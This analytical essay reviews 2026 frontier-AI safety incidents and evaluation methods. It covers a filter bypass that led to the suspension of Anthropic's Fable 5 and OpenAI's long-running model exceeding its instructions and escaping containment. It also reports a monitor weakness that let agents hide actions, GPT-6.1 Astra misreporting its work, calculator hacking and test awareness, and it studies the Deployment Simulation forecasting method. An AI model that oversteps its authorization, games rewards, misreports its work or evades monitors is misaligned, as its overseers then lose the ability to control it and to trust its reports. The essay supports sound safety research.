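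This argument has some merit. The contestants in Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak contest had also benefited from seeing immediately whether an attack had worked. But users who can't see a safeguard can't report that it has misfired, so outsiders would have found it very hard to correct Anthropic's low estimate of false alarms. Anthropic also could have learned that researchers would hate the idea before the public launch, by showing the paragraph to a dozen of them under a confidentiality agreement.

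Ordinary use did reveal how much the visible filters annoyed people. Many users complained that the filters were too broad, and Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, publicly called them "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic had expected this, having set the filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. It could still learn from the complaints which kinds of harmless work the filters affected most. It later updated the biology filters to reduce false alarms substantially, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

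### Amazon's bypass

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the suspension. Amazon's cloud division sells access to Claude and was a Glasswing launch partner, but the model it used in Glasswing did not have these filters, so it could not have found the bypass then.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the filters had been blocking as a precaution.

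If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison is a sensible way to judge severity, and anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat it. But it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A determined attacker might have used the same method on a harder target, where the weaker models would fail. After reviewing the evidence for about two weeks with the government and Amazon, Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models. That is reassuring, although Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion.

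With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. But the company's description makes the technique sound simple, so it might score fairly high on the third. The scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about the finding.

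### The government's decision

That Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Late that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

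The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, that evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban also applied to the company's own foreign employees. It therefore threatened the company's internal use as well as its customers'.

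Little has been published about the reasons for the order. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive met White House officials shortly after his researchers got past the safeguards, that the officials decided to block access, and that President Trump approved. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

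Anthropic could have searched its three days of retained traffic for other people using the same technique. It doesn't mention such a search in its account of the episode, though on 12 June it had defended the 30-day rule as a way to investigate jailbreaks.

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that this standard would prevent any developer from releasing a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps. The government could reply that nobody knows on the first day how narrow a jailbreak is, and that a pause gives it time to find out. But other models that could do the same work stayed available throughout, so the pause kept little from attackers unless the method could do more than Amazon had shown.

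The suspension is poor evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 was. Amazon's researchers had shown that the filters had a gap, but the decision to respond with export controls was political. Another administration might have responded to the same finding by asking for a fix within a week. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to get past, so its purpose must have gone beyond that one gap.

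### The return on 1 July

On 26 June, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who kept trying could still get through, but Anthropic says that any response that gets through may not be detailed enough to help, and that each attempt gives its monitoring another chance to detect the attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

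The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging, even though other models could already do what the filter prevents.

Anthropic also opened a program through HackerOne for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began setting up a team to monitor these reports around the clock. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers earlier access to both the model and its safeguards. These testers will be attacking the version the public gets, which Glasswing's partners could not do. But they are unlikely to do much routine software debugging, so Anthropic will still need other early users to find out how often the filters interfere with such work.

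## OpenAI's long-running model: a pause after internal use, and the dispute over iterative deployment

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters after the model had reached the public. In the same year, OpenAI found serious faults in a model it had deployed only internally, and it suspended employees' access until it had better safeguards. OpenAI sees this as a success for iterative deployment, its practice of widening access to AI systems in steps and learning from each before taking the next. A critic praised the pause but doubts that the practice will keep working as models become more capable.

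### From first use to restored access

OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, an OpenAI post of 20 July 2026, is the main source for what happened inside the company.

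During limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes exceeded its instructions while pursuing assigned tasks. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behavior, so the company suspended access. At least one incident happened during an internal evaluation that was apparently meant to measure the model's research skill rather than its safety.

OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The monitor alerts the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. Leaving this decision to the user is sensible because they know best what the task required, but they also want it finished, and after a dozen false alarms they may resume the work without reading the next alert. OpenAI made the first version deliberately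 cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no counts. The model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays, because its actions vary by chance and OpenAI could not recreate every situation exactly.

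OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

### Why short tests miss failures in long runs

If a model had the same small chance of misbehaving in every hour of work, short tests would be enough. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 per hour, a 100-hour run would have about a 10% chance of including a failure, and so would 100 separate one-hour tests, which a developer could run in parallel in a morning.

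But the chance can rise during a run. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs. If a model starts to lose track of a restriction only after ten hours, a million one-hour tests would not reveal the problem.

Persistence has a similar effect. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction, a model that makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting past it at least once. Earlier models had stayed within their limits partly because they gave up, so OpenAI could learn little from their good behavior about how a more persistent model would behave.

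A long task is also harder to judge one action at a time, because each action may look acceptable even when the combined result is not. OpenAI's earlier controls were mostly designed to approve or block single actions.

More computing power doesn't fully solve this, because a task that takes a model three days also takes three days to test. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was too short to include a run as long as the longest one in its hacking incidents, which lasted about 34 hours. OpenAI now wants its evaluations to match real use in length as well as in subject.

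Long tasks also give a developer fewer trials to learn from. If 50 employees each start two long sessions a week, they produce 400 in four weeks. By the rule of three, 400 independent sessions without a serious failure would mean, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 130, which is not very low for a model that can work unsupervised for days. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI didn't publish how many people or sessions its quiet weeks covered.

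### The monitor's earlier record

OpenAI was already using software to monitor its coding agents. Over about five months ending in March 2026, the software reviewed tens of millions of internal trajectories and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, according to IT Brief UK. It flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and others they had not.

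The match with employees' reports is encouraging, but like Anthropic's search for its hacking incidents, it doesn't show that the software catches everything. Employees mostly report conspicuous problems, which are probably also the easiest for software to detect.

OpenAI reserves the highest alert level for rare and serious failures such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently and secretly pursues its own aims. The lack of such alerts is good evidence only if the monitor could see everything the agents did. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security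 overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told both organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also can't conclude much about the long-running model from the monitor's record up to March. Tens of millions of trajectories could reveal a very rare failure in the agents OpenAI was using at the time, but the new model keeps working where those agents stopped, so OpenAI needs to collect monitoring data on it too.

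### GPT-6.1 Astra and the tests before launch

On 28 September 2026, two months after the July post, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. No customer had used the model.

Internal tests had found that the model sometimes exceeded its authorization without checking back, and didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

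The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorized things. OpenAI had faced much the same problem with the long-running model.

This time, checks before launch were enough to find the faults. The faults were presumably common enough to show up in ordinary-sized tests, unlike the dishonest behavior that Anthropic found in fewer than 2 in a million of Mythos Preview's completions. OpenAI also knew what to look for by September and could compare the results with the previous model's. It had no launch test for sycophancy when it released GPT-4o.

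News reports did not identify the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI developed either of them from the long-running model's incidents. If it did, that would be strong evidence for its method, because OpenAI would have used a failure inside the company to keep a similar one from reaching the public.

Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That is reasonable, but it implies a lower bar for internal use. Deciding not to release a model doesn't by itself stop employees from using it.

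OpenAI had not completely solved the reporting problem when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A model can therefore qualify for release while doing worse than its public predecessor on something users care about. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved version.

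### Two practices with one name

OpenAI made its general case for iterative deployment in a March 2025 post, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to think of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do roughly everything a person can), as a single sudden event. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, people's use of the current system is the best guide to the next one's faults, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

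In that post, iterative deployment mostly meant releasing one model after another to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI used the same term for giving a single model to a small, monitored group before anyone else. The second practice is much safer because the company knows who has used the model and can withdraw it within minutes.

The success of a limited internal trial is therefore a poor argument for releasing models to the public. The long-running model's pause shows that OpenAI can learn from a limited deployment without any public users. The best evidence for public release comes from failures like Bing Chat's, which appeared when members of the public used it in ways the developer hadn't imagined, such as talking to it for two hours.

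Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought OpenAI's argument worked best for frequent releases with small changes, and that some new systems may differ too much from their predecessors for it to apply. His objection fits the long-running model well, since OpenAI had no earlier model as persistent. OpenAI could answer that this is why it began with limited internal use. Mowshowitz partly agrees with OpenAI, and in 2025 he supported making models available with proper precautions. But he thinks iterative deployment is great only if a developer uses it in part to decide when to stop.

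### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a model can cause harm even if the public can't use it. Testing products such as cars, toys and medical devices before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it. A thief might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended while working inside the company. A test just before public launch is too late to prevent any of this if employees have already been using the model for months.

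METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast those abilities before training. It also asked for better security, internal monitoring, disclosure of safety policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who must take strict precautions long before anyone uses their work.

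Events in 2026 supported METR's main point. In July, OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, though some of those incidents may have involved models that were already public. One of the long-running model's incidents also had effects outside the company, which seem to have been harmless but which OpenAI could not fully undo.

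A model can cause trouble even before employees start using it. On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access while it was still in training. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after blocking their internet access and having teams of agents search its defenses for weaknesses.

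OpenAI has a good reply to METR, at least about internal use. Earlier testing would not have revealed the long-running model's faults if it had used the same tests that missed them. Somebody has to be the first to give a new model real work, and a few employees under close monitoring are a better choice than millions of customers. METR would probably agree with much of this, since it also asked for internal monitoring and acknowledged that testing before public release is likely necessary and can prevent many harms.

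The reply is much weaker against the risk of theft, because suspending access stops a model from acting but doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights. METR points out that this makes training harder to reverse than deployment. A developer that plans to learn from a model's early use therefore needs strong security before the model exists.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's claim to have learned from experience depends partly on how it tells its own history. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It gave some news outlets a limited demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In its March 2025 post, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

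Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in discussions about the release of GPT-2. He accused the company of rewriting history, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). In his account, none of the caution over GPT-2 depended on expecting a sudden jump. He said OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which made the launch an early example of iterative deployment.

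Brundage seems to be right about the history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and in July 2026 it recommended much the same approach, starting with limited access and widening it later. Mowshowitz adds that the caution over GPT-2 looks silly only in hindsight. Critics had demanded that OpenAI publish the full model immediately, and it could not have recalled copies that people had downloaded. He thinks a developer can responsibly be more aggressive with a closed model, one it doesn't publish for download, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

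Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, and told developers to "just keep shipping", unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The cases of GPT-4o and Google Buzz show why this would be a bad rule. A small test group can rarely provide overwhelming evidence, so a developer that demands it before delaying a launch will nearly always overrule an uneasy expert or dismiss a single complaint.

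OpenAI could reply that a company that holds back many harmless models deprives people of useful tools, and that the public may then ignore its warning about a dangerous one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also doesn't fit the rule that Brundage feared. Jain described a model that narrowly missed a standard, and OpenAI stopped the release without claiming that disaster was imminent. But it made that decision after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and it may be less careful when fewer people are watching.

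Other critics object to learning from the public at all. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection is strong for faults that a developer could have found in private testing, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but weaker for faults that only varied public use can reveal. Withholding a model prevents those faults but doesn't help anyone find them.

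### Sutskever's change of mind

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who left in 2024, once seemed to have the clearest alternative to iterative deployment. His new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), planned a "straight shot" at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker systems along the way. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe".

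Sutskever still saw merit in a straight shot, because a company without products can avoid the difficult trade-offs that competition forces on others. The GPT-4o update is a fair example of such a trade-off, since OpenAI launched it after trial users had returned more often. But even under a straight shot, he expected SSI to release its system gradually. He said the plans differ mainly in what a company releases first.

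Sutskever had also come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, but his reason differed from OpenAI's. He wanted to persuade people of the danger, rather than find a model's faults. He thinks that most people, including most AI researchers, can't really imagine very powerful AI, and that seeing it work affects them far more than reading an essay about it. He predicted that companies would become much more cautious once AI felt powerful to them, and that governments and the public would want to act.

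Patel himself made the engineering argument that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. The comparison works well for failures that are visible and that somebody survives to correct. A plane crash is obvious, but people often enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, which made it harder to recognize as a failure. A superintelligence's worst failures might also leave nobody able to correct them.

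A straight shot has a similar weakness, because only SSI's employees might use the system before its first release, and they may all use it in much the same way. Sutskever expects a superintelligence to be like a very quick student who learns each job after being deployed, rather than a finished expert. If he is right, tests before release would cover only the system as it was before it learned those jobs.

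### Individual incidents and the underlying tendency

Mowshowitz makes the most direct objection to how OpenAI handled its long-running model. Responding to the July post, he praised the company for pausing the model and publishing a candid report, but he thinks it mostly treated the symptoms. In his view, the model's drive to finish a task overrode both its instructions and what the user obviously wanted. He doubts that forgetting was the real cause, so he expects better memory for instructions to help only somewhat.

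He accepts monitoring as an extra layer of protection but thinks it will fail as a long-term solution, because more capable models will do things that nobody designed the monitor to catch. He warns that a developer who keeps patching individual problems is "sitting on a time bomb".

A developer can reduce harm by making a model attempt fewer unwanted actions or by stopping more of the attempts. OpenAI's replay results mainly concern the second. Suppose a model makes 1,000 unwanted attempts a month and a monitor stops 99% of them, so 10 succeed. If employees give the model ten times as much work, 100 will succeed, even though the monitor still stops 99%. A model that rarely made such attempts would be safer even with a mediocre monitor.

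Repeated patching could also make the remaining failures harder to see. If OpenAI trains a model only against the unwanted actions its monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid detection as well as behave better. Mowshowitz suggests that the right response to frequent incidents may be to abandon the training run and start again, although he admits this would currently seem an unreasonably high standard.

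In its defense, OpenAI did try to change the model's behavior. It reports that better results on the evaluations drawn from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use, which would be surprising if the model had learned only to pass those tests. It also doesn't need to know exactly what causes a tendency in order to weaken it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon added that the company had taken away a "well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research. This counts in the company's favor, because employees who depend on a tool have reason to play down its faults.

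Two months after OpenAI described its new safeguards, GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond its authorization, which gives Mowshowitz some support. It suggests that the tendency can return when a developer trains for persistence, and that OpenAI will have to look for it in every new model. It doesn't show that the repairs to the long-running model failed, because Astra is a different model.

OpenAI could test the objection more directly by training a model against half of the known types of incident, then counting how often it attempts each type in a closed environment. If attempts at the types left out of training also became rarer, the training would have weakened the general tendency. If only the trained types became rarer, Mowshowitz would be right that OpenAI was patching. The model would have to behave in the test as it does in actual use, but Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more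 signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test.

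## Deployment Simulation: replaying old conversations in place of new users

OpenAI learned about its long-running model's faults by letting employees use it. In June 2026 it published a method, called Deployment Simulation, for finding some faults before anyone uses a new model. The developer takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the new one write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes the method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, including several results that make the method look weaker than it does in the summary. They work for OpenAI, and outsiders can't check their results against its private conversations.

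### From an old conversation to a forecast

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each message and everything before it, deletes everything after it, and has the candidate model write a new reply. If someone asked the current model how much rain fell in Lisbon last year, the candidate gets the same question with the same conversation before it, and might look up the figure or invent one.

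Software then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that aren't on the developer's list. The developer adds them and writes a fixed grading instruction for each item on the list. Another AI model applies these instructions to every reply. If it finds invented facts in 130 of 100,000 replies, the developer forecasts that 0.13% of the new model's replies to the public will contain them. After release, the developer applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the actual rates with the forecasts.

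Few safety tests produce a number that developers can later check against public use. OpenAI's standard tests of disallowed content use prompts chosen because earlier models answered them badly. A model's score on these tests helps compare it with its predecessor, but it doesn't show how often the public will get a bad answer.

Models also rarely recognize a replayed conversation as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

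### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers tried the method on four models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and 9 kinds of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and tested the method on the earlier models retrospectively.

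OpenAI reports that its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The next table shows some GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
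| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. But the rate of encouraging emotional reliance also more than doubled, and the simulation did not show the increase at all. That is worrying because of the earlier trouble with GPT-4o.

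Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's behavior better than simply assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2, but their results did not support this. The simulation's estimates were closer than GPT-5.2's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better on average. The simulation did better on behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't tell when to trust the simulation over the old figures.

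The simulation was better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Across the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare it with the difficult prompts, the simulation gave the right direction in 12 and the prompts in 7.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, according to their paper. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. They had not yet seen the outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. But a forecast finished after launch can't help a developer decide whether to launch, and the March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts. The researchers later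 corrected two errors in the data for these comparisons and reported the corrections, although both made their method look worse.

### Calculator hacking

The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, meaning cheating to earn rewards in training. Users can easily check a sum, but they might also wrongly believe that the model had consulted a source.

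If OpenAI had simulated GPT-5.1's deployment before releasing it in November 2025, the automated search would have found calculator hacking. The old conversations didn't need to contain any examples, because the new model produced the behavior in response to ordinary questions. This is the best evidence that the method can find a failure nobody was looking for, but it is a single case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behavior the researchers measured in any of these models.

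The method then made its worst GPT-5.4 forecast on the same behavior. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates, so any difference had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers suspect they ran the model through different software from what serves the public, a problem they have since corrected. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

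After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 700,000 independent conversations would put the rate of any new misbehavior below about 1 in 233,000. They claimed only a rate below 1 in 35,000, because their software might overlook an isolated case. They assumed that the software would recognize any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. To allow for up to ten such behaviors, they required each to have a 99.5% chance of appearing that often, which takes an average of 20 cases in 700,000 conversations, or 1 in 35,000. This limit is more realistic than the one from the rule of three, but it still depends on the software recognizing a behavior that appears ten times.

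### Simulating employees' coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may run hundreds of commands on one task, many of which change files or contact other systems. An untested model running these commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

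The researchers used about 120,000 agent trajectories from OpenAI employees to simulate internal use of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. The card's sample included work that employees had done with an unfinished version of GPT-5.5, so some internal use came before the simulation.

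OpenAI also tested whether its monitor, which grades severity from 0 to 4, would recognize a kind of misbehavior that its instructions didn't mention. When researchers removed the relevant category from the instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. Because people at OpenAI mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, a new and serious failure could occur in the simulation, get a 2, and go unread. OpenAI said it was working on ways to bring unusual cases with lower grades to people's attention.

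OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with 54,218 employee coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference in flags is too large to plausibly be chance, but Sol was an easy model to improve on, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did.

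Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. But this excluded only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor reads to judge misbehavior. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from a change in what Astra writes rather than in what it does.

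### WildChat and outside testers

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether these chats could replace private ones. The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the chats, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in ChatGPT.

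The old chats worked better than one might expect. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the WildChat simulations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in actual use, although the users in those chats had been talking to much older models.

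However, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents as for the others. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so that success may have been partly luck. The chats were from 2023, when people were not asking chatbots to do hours of coding work. About two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

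Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviors rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, a surprisingly small increase, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

The researchers then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat test may pick up a general tendency toward safe behavior, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence that the WildChat test can detect the most dangerous behavior.

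Outsiders can therefore run this kind of test, but they can't easily check the forecasts. OpenAI could measure the errors in forecasts made from WildChat only because it had the private conversations. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may be less useful for forecasting how the public will use another company's models. Other developers could show whether it is by publishing the same comparison for their own models.

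### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages would include one case on average and have a 37% chance of including none. A single case would also be a poor basis for estimating a rate.

The detection formula gives a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. But if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 80 times a week.

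Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could use stratified sampling, in which the developer replays more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then corrects for the imbalance. Suppose that 1 in 100 conversations involves deleting files, and that a model makes a disastrous mistake in 1 in 100,000 of those and never elsewhere. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. A million random conversations would contain 0.1 mistakes on average, while a million deletion requests would contain 10. The developer would divide the rate observed in deletion requests by 100 to estimate the rate for all conversations.

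The developer would have to search about 100 million conversations to collect a million deletion requests. It would also have to guess correctly that deletion is the dangerous subject. If the mistakes occurred mainly in conversations about medicine, this sample would miss most of them.

Deployment Simulation generates one reply to each prompt and counts it as good or bad, so it can't distinguish a safe prompt from one that nearly produced a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues can, because they measure each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply. But their method requires choosing a harmful behavior in advance, whereas a search of simulated conversations can find one that nobody had thought of. A developer could combine the two methods by measuring the chance of harmful replies to replayed conversations.

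Difficult prompts find failures quickly, but it is hard to turn the results into a rate. Williams and colleagues tried to do so by fitting each behavior's test scores to its actual rates in three earlier models, which are very few points for fitting a line. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, this method forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding out whether a model can fail in a particular way at all.

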